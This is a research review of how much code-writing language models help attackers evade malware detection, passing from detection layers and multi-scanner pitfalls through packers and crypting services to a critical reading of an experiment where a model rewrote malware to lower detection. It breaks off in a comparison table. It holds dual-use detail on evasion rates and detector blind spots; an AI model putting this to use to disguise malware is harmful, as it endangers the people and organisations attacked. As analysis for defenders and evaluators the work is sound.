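# How much code models help attackers evade malware detection: the evidence

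## How malware is detected and what counts as help to an attacker

Malware is software run on a computer against its owner's interests, for example to steal data, encrypt files for ransom, or give an outsider control of the machine. For decades, security companies have sold products that detect malware, and malware authors have altered their programs to evade them. They mostly do this with ordinary software tools. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself when it runs. An obfuscator makes code harder to read or to match against known malware, while keeping what the code does. Legitimate companies also use these tools to protect their own code from copying.

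Attackers can also use large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can write working code. They can ask a model to rewrite an existing malicious program, write a new one, or write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. How much this helps them evade detection depends on the type of detector and on how well they would have done with a packer or an obfuscator alone.

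### The checks a file meets

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the chain of checks that a typical security product applies to a program, such as one an employee receives as an email attachment. The product starts with precise checks that need little computation, and runs each later check only if the earlier ones have not determined whether the program is malicious.

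Malware detection starts with blocklists and signatures. A blocklist contains fingerprints of files that analysts know to be malicious. Each fingerprint is a short number computed from the whole file, so changing a single byte produces a different one. A signature is looser because it describes a pattern, such as a run of bytes or a piece of text, that many files of one malware family share. Souppaya and Scarfone's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (2013), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that antivirus products find malware primarily by looking for traits of known specimens. It judges this highly effective against known malware and much less so against malware tailored to its target.

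If nothing matches, a machine-learning classifier, a statistical model trained on large numbers of files already labelled malicious or harmless, scores the file. It does not run the program but works from a list of numbers that describe the file. In *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset covering 3.2 million files, the list for a Windows program has 2,568 entries. They cover the file's size, how random its bytes look, the layout of its sections, the presence of 76 telltale strings or string patterns, details of its digital signature, and errors that occur when software tries to parse it. A basic classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained on 52 weeks of files caught 94.48% of the malicious files from the following 12 weeks, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It did worse on malware families absent from its training data.

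Signatures and file-reading classifiers are both forms of static detection, which judges a file by its contents without running it. Changing a file's form can therefore make them less effective. In a packed program, the scanner finds an unpacking routine and a block of scrambled bytes, and the strings and instructions it would have recognised appear only once the program runs. Attackers can also produce many variants that are meant to behave like the original, a technique known as polymorphism. Kaya and colleagues write that static methods can readily be bypassed in these ways. But packing can also make a file look more suspicious, because the classifier measures features such as unusually random bytes and malformed headers. Harley and Canto (2011), in *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning*, point out that packers are also used on legitimate software, so a product that flags every packed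 file will raise false alarms.

Behavioural detection judges a program by what it does when it runs. An analyst or automated system can run the file in a sandbox, an isolated and usually virtual computer, and record its actions, such as which files it opens and which processes it starts. Changing how the code looks on disk matters much less here, because ransomware, for example, still has to encrypt the victim's files (though a rewrite can also change some of a program's actions). But some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and stays inactive if so, and Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 80% of malware evades sandboxes. A sandbox run also takes too long to finish while a user waits for an attachment to open.

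The last check therefore takes place on the employee's own computer, after the program has started. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that watches activity on computers, raises alerts, and can block a program or isolate a machine. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House memorandum that told US agencies to adopt EDR, describes it as combining continuous real-time monitoring and data collection with automated, rule-based response and analysis. It lists polymorphic malware among the threats that EDR helps with. EDR products also send records from each machine, known as telemetry, to a central place, where defenders can connect events that would look harmless individually.

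Behavioural detection can withstand changes to a program's form and still miss much of the malware on real computers. Kaya and colleagues tested machine-learning methods that catch about 95% of malware in sandbox recordings, at a 1% false-alarm rate. On recordings that a security company had collected from real computers, a detector trained on sandbox data found about 17% of the malware, and one trained on data from real computers found about 49%. The malware in this dataset was harder to detect than average because the company's defences had missed it at the time, which explains part of the drop. Adjusting the sandbox test for that difficulty lowered its figure from 95% to roughly 60%. The rest of the drop is largely because the same program can behave quite differently on different computers. These were research classifiers, whereas a full EDR product adds rules and often human analysts.

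### What a multi-scanner result measures

Few researchers have a company's full set of defences to experiment on, so many use VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file to see which antivirus products flag it. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service runs over 70 antivirus scanners and website blocklists. Researchers usually report a detection rate, which here means the share of scanners that flag one file. If 50 of 70 scanners flag the original and only 20 flag a variant, that doesn't show that the variant would get past most companies' defences.

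This has several problems. The service gives no overall verdict, so researchers choose their own cut-off for calling a file malicious, and *Maat* (2020) notes that a fixed cut-off goes out of date as VirusTotal changes the scanners it includes. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, reviewed 115 academic papers that relied on the service. In 50 of them, one scanner's alarm was enough to label a file malicious, and 104 used only one snapshot of the results. But verdicts often change. Zhu and colleagues had more than 14,000 files rescanned daily for over a year and found that more than half of all verdict changes were reversed the next day. They also found groups of scanners whose verdicts were strongly correlated, so ten lost detections may represent far fewer than ten independent failures.

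The scanners on VirusTotal also differ from the products that companies install. Harley and co-author Canto, an engineer at the firm then behind VirusTotal, explained in 2011 that the service ran command-line versions, which could lack the desktop product's behavioural analysis and firewall. They argued that a fair test requires running each sample on a real machine with the complete product installed. VirusTotal still says that its engines sometimes differ from the commercial versions. Vendors very often configure them specially for the service, with stronger heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files) or signatures still under test.

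So the error can go in either direction. Zhu and colleagues compared the VirusTotal and desktop versions of 36 vendors' products, using 120 ransomware files that they had disguised with commercial obfuscation tools. Every vendor's two versions disagreed on some files, on average 25.4% of one set of 60 and 29.2% of the other. 25 of the 36 vendors had higher average recall (the share of malicious files caught) on VirusTotal than on the desktop. The desktop products were offline in this comparison, and reconnecting them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

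Static scanning is only one of the defences between a file and a company's data. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) uses the example of Vawtrak, a program for stealing banking credentials that its developers wrapped in three layers of disguise. An email filter may block such a file because of who sent it, without recognising the malware. If the file gets through, the hidden program still has to unpack and act, and a defender can stop it then. A low detection count on VirusTotal is therefore decent evidence about static scanning on one day, but weak evidence about an EDR product, which analyses events that a file scan does not produce.

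### Uplift is a difference

A language model can produce malware that evades a scanner and still be of little use to attackers, if they could have evaded the scanner anyway. The word uplift refers to the change that a model makes: the change in an attacker's success, cost or time when a model is added to the tools already available. For success, the definition is a subtraction:

*uplift = success with existing tools plus a model − success with existing tools alone*

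The second term is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the model. Some AI developers use the same comparison to define the capability thresholds at which they require stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold as "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)".

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker runs 100 malicious files through a packer, and 40 get past a scanner. When the attacker uses the packer together with a language model, 46 get past. The uplift from the model is 6 percentage points. The headline "AI-assisted malware evades detection 46% of the time" would be accurate, but most of that evasion would be due to the packer. If the two runs used separate random samples of 100 files, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so chance alone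 could easily produce a 6-point gap. Running the same 100 files both ways usually gives a more precise comparison.

The change in cost or time is likewise the figure with existing tools plus the model minus the figure with existing tools alone, but here a negative result helps the attacker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that preparing the 100 files takes ten hours with the packer alone and four hours with the packer and the model. The change is minus six hours, which would count as uplift even if exactly 40 files got through in both cases. The totals should cover all the money and time spent, including the fees for using the model and the hours someone spends checking its output.

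*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. It proposes comparing the time a model takes to complete a task with the time humans and non-AI tools take. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts from a baseline with little or no use of AI, then estimates changes in the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Evading detection mainly affects the chance of success, so even a large increase in that chance is only one of the factors that determine the harm.

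It may also be a gain on a step that was never holding attackers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give phishing emails as an example. Models write these well, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count dropped suddenly that year when a provider of free domain names shut down. The likely explanation, in their view, is that writing the emails was not the bottleneck. (They allow that adoption might simply have been slow.)

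Uplift also depends on the attacker's skill, and an average over novices and experts would hide the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice using a packer gets 10 of 100 files past a scanner, or 35 with a model's help as well, while an expert goes from 60 to 62. The novice's uplift is 25 percentage points and the expert's is 2, although the novice with a model still does much worse than the expert without one. The expert's small uplift may matter more than its size suggests, because help to experts can produce attacks that defenders have not met before, while help to novices mainly adds attackers at a level defenders already face.

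There is no safe general rule about which group gains more. Murray and colleagues found no uniform pattern across nine attack scenarios, though their figures are estimates from human experts and from language models standing in for experts, not measurements of attacks. Trials with people can also understate what a model could contribute to someone who used it better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several models beat expert baselines on several biology benchmarks, but the models alone often beat the novices using them.

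### Four conditions for counting a result as uplift

A reported drop in detection is evidence that a code model helps attackers only if the altered file still works, the model is compared with a tool attackers would realistically use, the detector is one that defenders use, and the gain lasts after defenders update it.

Functionality preservation, whether a variant still does what the original did, comes first because a failure there can reverse a result. A scanner that ignores a broken file has not missed working malware, so broken files should not count as evasions. If 8 of the 46 files in the first invented example no longer run properly, the model-assisted total falls to 38, below the packer's 40 (assuming the packer broke none). Checking is laborious but possible. For their scanner comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran each of the 120 disguised ransomware files by hand in a virtual machine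 to confirm it still carried out its malicious actions.

A realistic baseline is a non-AI tool, such as a packer, that an attacker could use for the same purpose. Many experiments could show a large effect by comparing a model's variants with the unaltered original, since scanners already know the original and almost any change will lower its detection rate. The effort put into the model and the baseline also has to match. If the model gets twenty attempts at each file and the packer gets one, some of the difference comes from the extra attempts.

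A classifier that researchers trained on public data is a convenient target. They can learn something about static machine learning from results against it, but little about how an attack would fare against a company that also runs EDR. Laboratory tests in general can understate an attacker's chances as well as overstate them. Kaya and colleagues found that detectors' performance fell from 95% in the laboratory to 17% on real computers.

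Durability, or how long evasion lasts, is probably the easiest condition for experiments to skip. Even uploading a file to VirusTotal can shorten evasion, because VirusTotal shares results with participating security companies, which use them to improve their products. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no scanner on VirusTotal flagged at first. When the service rescanned them at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. The collection includes only files that scanners eventually caught, so it cannot show how often evasion lasts, but it does show that files no scanner flags at first can be detected within weeks or months. Research on disguising code rarely tests how an opponent might respond. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, examined 571 papers on obfuscation and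 its analysis, and only 7 both introduced a new technique and tested such a response.

How long a gain in evasion has to last depends on the attack. De Sutter and colleagues describe the malware author's aim as delaying detection until the program has earned enough money or done enough damage. A few days may be enough for a ransomware gang, while a spy who wants to stay in a network for a year needs much longer. An attacker could also replace each variant as soon as scanners can recognise it, and a model that writes new variants with little effort would help with that. But packers and obfuscators can also produce new variants, so only what the model adds beyond those tools counts as help.

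## What packers, obfuscators and other older tools achieve

Malware authors had easy ways to disguise a program long before language models could write code. An off-the-shelf packer works on a finished program, so its user doesn't need the source code or programming skill. Some commercial obfuscators, which their makers call protectors, combine packing with encryption and often translate the program's instructions into a custom language that only an interpreter inside the file can run.

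### How common they are

*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) checked 100,000 malicious Windows files from 2016 to 2020 for known packers. Among the files that ran, the share with a known packer rose from 3.1% for 2016 to 8.9% for 2019, then fell to 6.2% for 2020. The free packer UPX accounted for about 75% of the packed files in the study's malware collections, and another packer, ASPack, for 12%. Protectors were rarer, at 0.9% to 2.8% a year. Among files from targeted campaigns, such as those run by spies, 7.6% had a known packer and 3.9% a protector, so skilled groups use these tools too.

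In another collection, with 100 files from each of 697 malware families, 24.5% of the files had a known packer. Weighting rare and common families equally may explain part of the gap, but this collection also came from a different source and a single month.

All of these figures are probably too low. Maffia and colleagues used a tool that recognises popular packers by their signatures, and they note that it misses custom ones. Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*, later tested the same tool on two sets of packed files, and it identified the right packer for 48% of one set and 40% of the other. If it did equally badly on the earlier files, the true share with known packers would be two to two and a half times as high, and files with custom packers would add to that share.

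### What a disguise costs

Attackers who want something better than a free packer can pay for a service that police call crypting. The US Justice Department defines crypting as using software to make malware difficult for antivirus programs to detect. In 2020 Romanian police arrested two people on suspicion of running two such services, CyberSeal and Dataprotector. According to Europol figures reported by CyberScoop, more than 1,560 alleged criminals had used the services, at prices from $40 to $300. The suspects also allegedly let customers test their malware against antivirus software for as little as $7. INCIBE's *Two suspects arrested for managing malware encryption services* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the services had been on sale since 2010, with regular updates and customer support.

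The trade continued after those arrests. In May 2025 US, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four domains that supported a crypting business (The Hacker News, 2025). One of them belonged to AVCheck, a site where criminals could check whether antivirus products would catch their files. Dutch police described it as one of the largest services of its kind and, according to The Record, called crypting an "essential step in deploying malware". A decade of paying customers suggests that the demand is real, though police have some reason to stress the importance of a business they have just closed. Criminals presumably pay for private testing because VirusTotal, which scans files for free, passes its results to security companies.

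A novice with $300 could already buy a disguise that a specialist kept up to date. A language model that produced an equally good disguise would save the novice up to $300 and perhaps spare them some of the risk of dealing with criminals, but it would not give them a new ability.

### Packing against antivirus products and classifiers

The clearest before-and-after measurement of a packer's effect comes from *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018). Fleshman, Raff and colleagues scanned about 80,000 Windows files, half of them malicious, with four commercial antivirus products and two machine-learning classifiers, then packed the files with UPX and scanned them again. The paper identifies the antivirus products only by number because their licences forbade naming them in a comparison.

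| Detector | Malware caught, original files | Malware caught, packed files | Harmless files wrongly flagged, original | Harmless files wrongly flagged, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus 1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Antivirus 2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Antivirus 3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Antivirus 4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Classifier using short byte sequences | 98.7% | 95.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% |
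| Neural network reading the whole file | 97.2% | 92.2% | 9.3% | 31.9% |

UPX, a free tool that takes no account of the detector, cut one product's detection rate (the share of malicious files it flagged) by almost 39 percentage points and another's by 8, but slightly raised Antivirus 4's. Fleshman and colleagues take the rise as evidence that Antivirus 4 could undo UPX and look at the program inside. A model that got 35% of malicious files past Antivirus 1 would do worse than UPX did, but one that got 35% past Antivirus 4 would do much better.

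Packing reduced the classifiers' detection rates by only 4 to 5 percentage points, but it made them flag far more harmless software. Most of the packed files in their training data were malicious, so they had probably learned to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) describes the same bias in the datasets researchers now use to train malware classifiers. A company could hardly use a classifier that flags a quarter of legitimate packed programs. It would probably have to make the classifier less sensitive, which would let more packed malware through.

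These numbers don't measure how well current products perform. Fleshman and colleagues chose products that were not advertised as mainly driven by machine learning, and they switched off cloud features that might have uploaded their files. The vendors had probably seen much of the malware before, though, which would have helped their products. More recent evidence from Android apps suggests that packing still makes malware harder to detect. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) found that antivirus engines can warn that an app is packed, but most cannot extract the real code, so they struggle to tell packed malware from packed harmless apps.

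The 2018 experiment by Fleshman and colleagues also tested a published research program that hides a malicious routine inside a harmless application, and it was more effective than UPX. It successfully infected 13,560 of their harmless files. Three of the antivirus products flagged between 0.7% and 1.3% of the infected files, about as many as they had wrongly flagged before the infection. Antivirus 4 flagged 32.9%, about a third of which it had already flagged when they were clean. The two classifiers flagged 15% and 19%, but they had flagged nearly all of those beforehand. So without any AI, an attacker could come close to completely evading most static detectors of the time.

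### Programs that search for a version that passes

A packer makes one kind of change and does not check whether it worked. Researchers have written programs that alter a malicious file, test it against a detector, and alter it again if the detector still flags it. Some of these programs choose each change at random. Others use reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning, to learn by trial and error which changes are most likely to evade detection.

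Fleshman and colleagues tested random changes on 1,000 malicious files. Their program made up to ten changes to each file, chosen from nine types that should not affect what the file does. Between 13% and 78% of the files got past the antivirus products, depending on the product. Three files got past one classifier and 20 got past the other, and most of those had been borderline cases before the changes. The antivirus products missed more files with each further change, while the classifiers' results levelled off after three or four.

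Choosing the changes by reinforcement learning rather than at random seems to have helped little. Fleshman and colleagues were partly repeating an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, in which random changes got malware past a classifier 13% of the time and reinforcement learning raised this to 16%. The sample was only 200 files, so chance could explain the difference. When Fleshman and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, it did not change their results.

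A language model that rewrites a file, receives the detector's verdict and tries again is also running a search. The fair baseline is therefore a random search with the same number of attempts against that detector, rather than a single pass through a packer.

### Known tools leave traces

Every well-known tool leaves its own marks on the files it produces, and defenders who have studied the tool can look for them. This is the main argument against treating these results as a fixed benchmark. Fleshman and colleagues showed this with the program that hides malicious routines in harmless applications. They applied it to their training data to produce 235,865 altered files, then trained a new classifier that told altered files from unaltered ones with 97.6% accuracy. The alteration was therefore detectable, and the detectors had missed such files because they had seen too few examples.

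Defenders do not always use the traces. Zhong and colleagues used about 160,000 Windows programs from 2017 to 2026 to study the tools that analysts use to identify packers. To determine which packer had produced each file, they ran 81 unpackers on the files and looked at which ones succeeded. On a separate set of test files, the open-source tools named the right packer for 44.8% of packed files on average and detected packing in 63.6%. The best tool recognised 77% of the 32-bit files packed with UPX, but no tool recognised more than about 3% of those disguised with one commercial protector.

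Zhong and colleagues then pooled the tools' existing rules and added new ones that they had taken from the code of public unpackers. On the test files, the share with a correctly named packer rose to 89.6%, and the share recognised as packed rose to at least 99.0%. Most of the evidence had therefore been in the files all along. Recognising the packer also has practical value, because an analyst who knows which packer an author used can often undo it. After these corrections and the unpacking that followed, 14 methods for sorting malware into categories became more precise, by 13.6 percentage points on average. (One method that had failed almost completely beforehand accounts for much of this. Without it the gain was 7.4 points.)

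The 99% figure is the share of packed files that the tools recognised. It doesn't count false alarms, so a rule that called every file packed would score 100%. According to earlier work summarised in *ViPER* (2026), which proposes a new detector for packed malware, rules that look for unusually random bytes also flag compressed archives, installers and media files.

Attackers can also change the tool. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) notes that malware authors often customise their packers, and that detectors for particular packers fail on new or modified ones. Zhong and colleagues' method of establishing ground truth requires a working unpacker, so it probably leaves out many of these harder cases. The paid services also include regular updates, presumably because each disguise stops working after a while.

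The strength of the baseline therefore depends a lot on which older tool a researcher picks. An unmodified copy of UPX is about the easiest packer to recognise, so comparing a language model only with UPX is likely to overstate how much the model helps. A paid service that was up to date on the day of the test would be a much harder baseline to beat, and a more realistic one for criminals who can afford it.

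### EDR products against attacks made without AI

Disguising a file is less useful against EDR products, but they also missed attacks before language models could have contributed much to them. In *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) set out to test eleven leading products against four scripted attacks, each starting with a file that an employee might open after receiving an email. An expanded version of the study covers more products, including some simpler endpoint protection software, and counts 112 attacks. More than half succeeded, and most of those raised no alert. Only a handful of the EDR products detected all four attacks.

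The test was hard by design. The two researchers knew how EDR products work and built their attacks to attract as little attention as possible, so an attacker with a bought tool and no expertise would probably have done worse. They tested the products without the firewalls and other defences a company would normally have, and without security staff, who might have followed up a weak alert. Four attacks are also too few to rank the products. The study does show that skilled people could get past many commercial EDR products in 2021 with existing tools, so an AI-assisted attack that did the same would not by itself show uplift.

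The advantage could disappear quickly here too. One product stopped only one of the four attacks, but a later version stopped all four.

Larger tests exist, but their results are easy to misread. In 2018 MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, began running yearly tests in which its staff imitate the methods of known hacking groups and record how each vendor's product responds. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses the first four rounds, in which 37 vendors took part. After one round the security company CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection across all 20 steps of the attack, which were made up of 174 smaller steps. According to Shen and colleagues, the product recorded nothing for 22 of the smaller steps and recorded another 88 without raising an alarm, so it raised alarms on only 64, or 37%. They found similar gaps between other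 vendors' claims and results.

The 100% and 37% figures don't measure the chance of stopping the attack, because a defender might need only one good alarm early on, some of the smaller steps matter much less than others, and an alarm achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. A study of one security operations centre found that its analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% related to real attacks. Researchers who report "evasion" of EDR should therefore say whether the product failed to record the activity, recorded it without raising an alarm, or raised an alarm without blocking anything, since these are very different results for an attacker.

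### When the product changes during the test

Even in a careful EDR experiment, the product can behave differently from one day to the next, a problem that affects file scanning less. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, encountered this while testing how well two language models could choose security settings for Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used product that includes EDR. The attacker was an automated penetration-testing program (one that breaks into a network to find its weaknesses) sold by Horizon3.ai, where both authors work. It attacked a laboratory network of eight computers 20 times over nine days.

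The researchers ran a baseline attack before each comparison, with none of the models' settings in place. In the baseline of 18 May 2026, the product's automatic response made 111 blocks on actions by user accounts it had isolated. On 20 May, on the same network with the same settings, it made 991. It also used types of block that had not appeared in the earlier records. Neither the researchers nor the models had changed anything that would explain these differences.

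The cause is hard to identify because Microsoft does not disclose how the automatic response makes its decisions. Alerts left over from earlier attacks can make it more aggressive, and in early trials they led it to stop several attacks in a row almost immediately. The researchers later cleared this history thoroughly between runs, and the next two baselines recorded 2 and 71 blocks. The attacking program also took a different route from run to run. The raw counts probably exaggerate how much the product's decisions changed, because in later runs it isolated essentially one account, and a single decision could block hundreds of actions.

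Whatever the cause, this kind of drift can ruin a comparison between a model and an older tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher tests a packer on Monday and 40 of 100 attacks succeed. By Wednesday the product has become stricter, and the packer would now succeed only 25 times. The researcher doesn't know this, tests the model's variants on Wednesday, and sees 35 succeed. The model appears to be 5 points worse than the packer when it is really 10 points better:

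*measured difference (−5) = real difference on Wednesday (+10) + change in the packer's success since Monday (−15)*

If the product had become more lenient instead, the same mistake would have led to a finding of uplift where there was none. Running more attacks on each day would only measure the wrong difference more precisely.

Alternating the two kinds of attack would spread the drift over both, but only if the researcher clears the product's history after every run. Otherwise a noisy attack with the packer could make the product more sensitive just before the attack with the model. Attacking two identical networks at the same time would avoid most of this problem but cost more. Prinos and Brush warn that a single baseline may no longer be representative several attacks later, so repeating the baseline throughout the experiment would at least show how large the drift was.

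They also found that the product's records are a poor measure of success. The attacking program logged 15 cases in which its code reached a machine but something stopped it from running, and two of these had no matching block in the product's records. The product logs certain rules at most once an hour for each process, so a rule that stopped ten actions could appear to have stopped one. One rule meant to catch credential theft fired 55 times during the experiment, but mostly on ordinary Windows activity. A researcher who only counted alerts could therefore mistake a missed attack for one the product caught, or a blocked attack for one that evaded it.

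## Experiments in rewriting existing malware

Most researchers who test whether language models can hide malware start with a program that scanners already recognise. They ask a model to change the program's code but not what it does, then count how many scanners still flag it. In the most detailed of these experiments, the model rewrote source code, the text that programmers write, whereas a packer wraps a finished program. For many kinds of malware, a compiler must then turn the source code into a file that a computer can run. This limits who could use the method, because an attacker who has bought or copied a finished program usually doesn't have its source code. The malware's developers have it, and so does anyone who finds a leaked copy.

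### Ten programs and 618 variants

*LLMalMorph* (2025) used ten malicious Windows programs whose source code was already public, including four kinds of ransomware, two programs that steal passwords and one that secretly controls a victim's desktop. The researchers chose only programs with a detection rate of at least 60%, which left plenty of room for the rate to fall. They ran Codestral, an open model (one that anyone can download) from 2024, on a single graphics card.

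Codestral rewrote one function (a block of code that does a particular job) at a time. After each rewrite, the researchers compiled the program and saved it as a new variant, so the first variant had one rewritten function, the second had that one plus another, and so on. The model rewrote 103 functions across the ten programs, and did so separately for six types of change, which produced 618 variants. Because many variants differ from the next by a single function, the sample is closer to 60 series of near-copies (one for each program and type of change) than to 618 independent tests.

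The process also needed a person to fix programs that failed to compile. One of the researchers, an expert in altering malware to evade classifiers, corrected the syntax, adjusted the project's settings, or restored code that the model had left unfinished. The researchers kept these repairs to a minimum. They think an attacker who knows C and C++ and how Windows programs are written could do the same work, a requirement that rules out most complete novices.

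To measure detection, they submitted each variant to VirusTotal three times and averaged the share of scanners that flagged it. The results for seven of the programs were:

| Program | Scanners flagging the original | Scanners flagging the average variant | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 72.0% | 40.7% | −31.3 |
| RansomWar | 65.7% | 50.3% | −15.5 |
| HiddenVNC | 76.5% | 64.7% | −11.8 |
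| Dexter | 83.0% | 72.2% | −10.8 |
| Fungus | 73.6% | 63.2% | −10.5 |
| Conti | 65.3% | 63.7% | −1.6 |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 70.3% | −1.4 |

The average for an eighth program, Predator, hardly changed. The other two, Prosto and RedPetya, had individual variants that fell 9 and 16 points below the original.

Exeinfector, which had the largest drop in detection, was the simplest program, with only four functions. Exeinfector and RansomWar were the only programs in which the model rewrote every function the researchers had selected as eligible. In Conti, a ransomware program of more than 8,000 lines, the model rewrote 15% of the eligible functions. Rewriting more of Conti might have lowered its detection rate further, but it would also have required more repairs and created more chances to break the program. Within a single program, rewriting more functions did not reliably lower the detection rate,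 which sometimes went back up.

For six of the seven programs in the table, more than half of the scanners still flagged the average variant. Just under 30% flagged even the best variants of Exeinfector and RansomWar, which would be about 20 scanners out of 70. But a company normally runs only one or two antivirus products. If an attacker didn't know which product a victim used, and each scanner was equally likely, rewriting Fungus would have raised the chance that the victim's scanner would miss it from about 26% to 37%. That would be a real gain for an attacker if the file still worked, but it applies only to the file scan, and the experiment did not include an EDR product.

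The researchers also report that 449 of the 618 variants (72.7%) had a lower detection rate than the original. This total includes even the smallest drops. With 70 scanners and three scans, a single changed verdict would lower a variant's average detection rate by about half a percentage point, which could be enough to include it in the total. Zhu and colleagues found that more than half of such verdict changes reversed the next day, so some of the 449 may be noise.

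Hybrid Analysis, a second scanning service, produced broadly similar results, with average drops of 8 to 14 points for four programs. Its figures are harder to interpret because it sometimes skipped the antivirus scan and based its score on other methods, which caused sudden jumps. Some rewrites also made a program easier for the service to detect. The researchers suspect that in one case the model had added a protective technique that scanners already recognized.

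### How many variants still worked

A program can compile without errors and no longer do what its author intended. To check this, the researchers ran the originals and the variants in a sandbox and recorded the requests that each made to Windows, such as requests to open a file or start a process. These requests are known as API calls. They then found the longest series of calls that appeared in both recordings in the same order, and calculated:

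*score = length of the shared series ÷ number of calls the original made*

If the original made 500 calls and the variant made 485 of them in the same order (invented numbers), the score would be 0.97. Extra calls in between did not lower the score. A variant passed if it scored at least 0.96, a threshold the researchers chose after comparing sandbox reports for some variants in detail.

This test is reasonable but indirect. A working variant could fail it by doing the same job through different calls, and one of the six types of change was meant to replace calls. A variant could also pass even if the missing 4% included the most important step, such as encrypting the files. Like any sandbox test, it covers only what the program did on that machine during that run.

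The researchers applied the test to the variants with lower detection rates. When detection was measured with VirusTotal, the share of those variants that passed was 86% for RedPetya, 75% for Exeinfector and HiddenVNC, 67% for Dexter and 56% for RansomWar. Most variants of the other five programs failed, with pass rates of 42% for Prosto, 37% for Predator, 31% for Fungus, 30% for Babuk and 20% for Conti. The paper's headline claim, that at least 66% of evasive variants kept their function in four programs, therefore describes the four best results out of ten.

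Based on the percentages for each program, roughly 230 of the 449 variants passed. So about 37% of all 618 variants both had a lower detection rate and kept their function by this measure, about half the headline figure of 72.7%.

Broken variants may also have made the drop in detection look larger than it was. Codestral rewrote parts of Conti that the ransomware depends on, including the code that finds the drives to encrypt. The type of change that lowered detection most consistently also often failed to preserve function in Fungus, Conti and Babuk. Some scanners may have stopped flagging those files because the malicious behaviour, or the code for it, was no longer intact. The averages in the table above include both working and broken variants.

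### Where the 91% comes from

The paper's abstract also gives a much higher success rate, up to 91%, against a machine-learning classifier. The researchers tested three classifiers, each set to flag no more than about 0.1% of harmless files. Two of them missed all ten original programs, so they could not be used to measure evasion. The third, MalGraph, which analyses how the parts of a program call one another, flagged four of the originals: Fungus, Dexter, Conti and Babuk.

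With four programs and six types of change, there were 24 combinations. The 91% comes from just one of them, in which 10 of 11 Babuk variants got past MalGraph. In 15 combinations, none did. Overall, 54 of the 276 variants succeeded, or about 20%.

Even the success rate of 10 out of 11 is weaker evidence than it seems, because each variant contained all the rewritten functions of the one before. If the second rewritten function was enough to evade MalGraph, the nine later variants could have evaded it just because they contained that function too. The rate also counted variants whether or not they still worked, and only 30% of Babuk's variants with lower VirusTotal detection had passed a test of whether they did.

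### The human hours

The researchers recorded how long the repairs took, which few studies of this kind do. They spent 13.67 hours in total, or about 80 seconds per variant. The 449 variants whose detection rate fell took 11.70 hours, and the rest took 1.97 hours. The successful variants took longer on average, about 94 seconds compared with 42, probably because larger changes to the code caused both more errors and more missed detections.

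The total comes to about three and a half minutes for each of the 230 or so variants that also kept their function. That is little time, but it assumes someone who already knows how to repair such code, and it doesn't include preparing the source code, running the model or testing the results. A packer needs no source code and no repairs. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors and could fix many of them without help, so the repair time is likely the most outdated part of the experiment.

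### Compared with Malguise

None of these figures shows uplift on its own, since a tool without a language model might have done as well. The researchers made one comparison with such a tool, Malguise, introduced in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024). Malguise uses search to evade detection and works on finished Windows files, so it needs no source code. Its developers reported success rates above 95% against three research classifiers, including MalGraph.

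The *LLMalMorph* researchers ran Malguise on the four programs that MalGraph had flagged. It got Fungus, Dexter and Babuk past the classifier but failed with Conti. They then submitted all four altered files to VirusTotal:

| Program | Original | Malguise, one file | LLMalMorph, average of all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 73.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 78.2% | 72.2% |
| Conti | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.7% |
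| Babuk | 71.8% | 72.7% | 70.3% |

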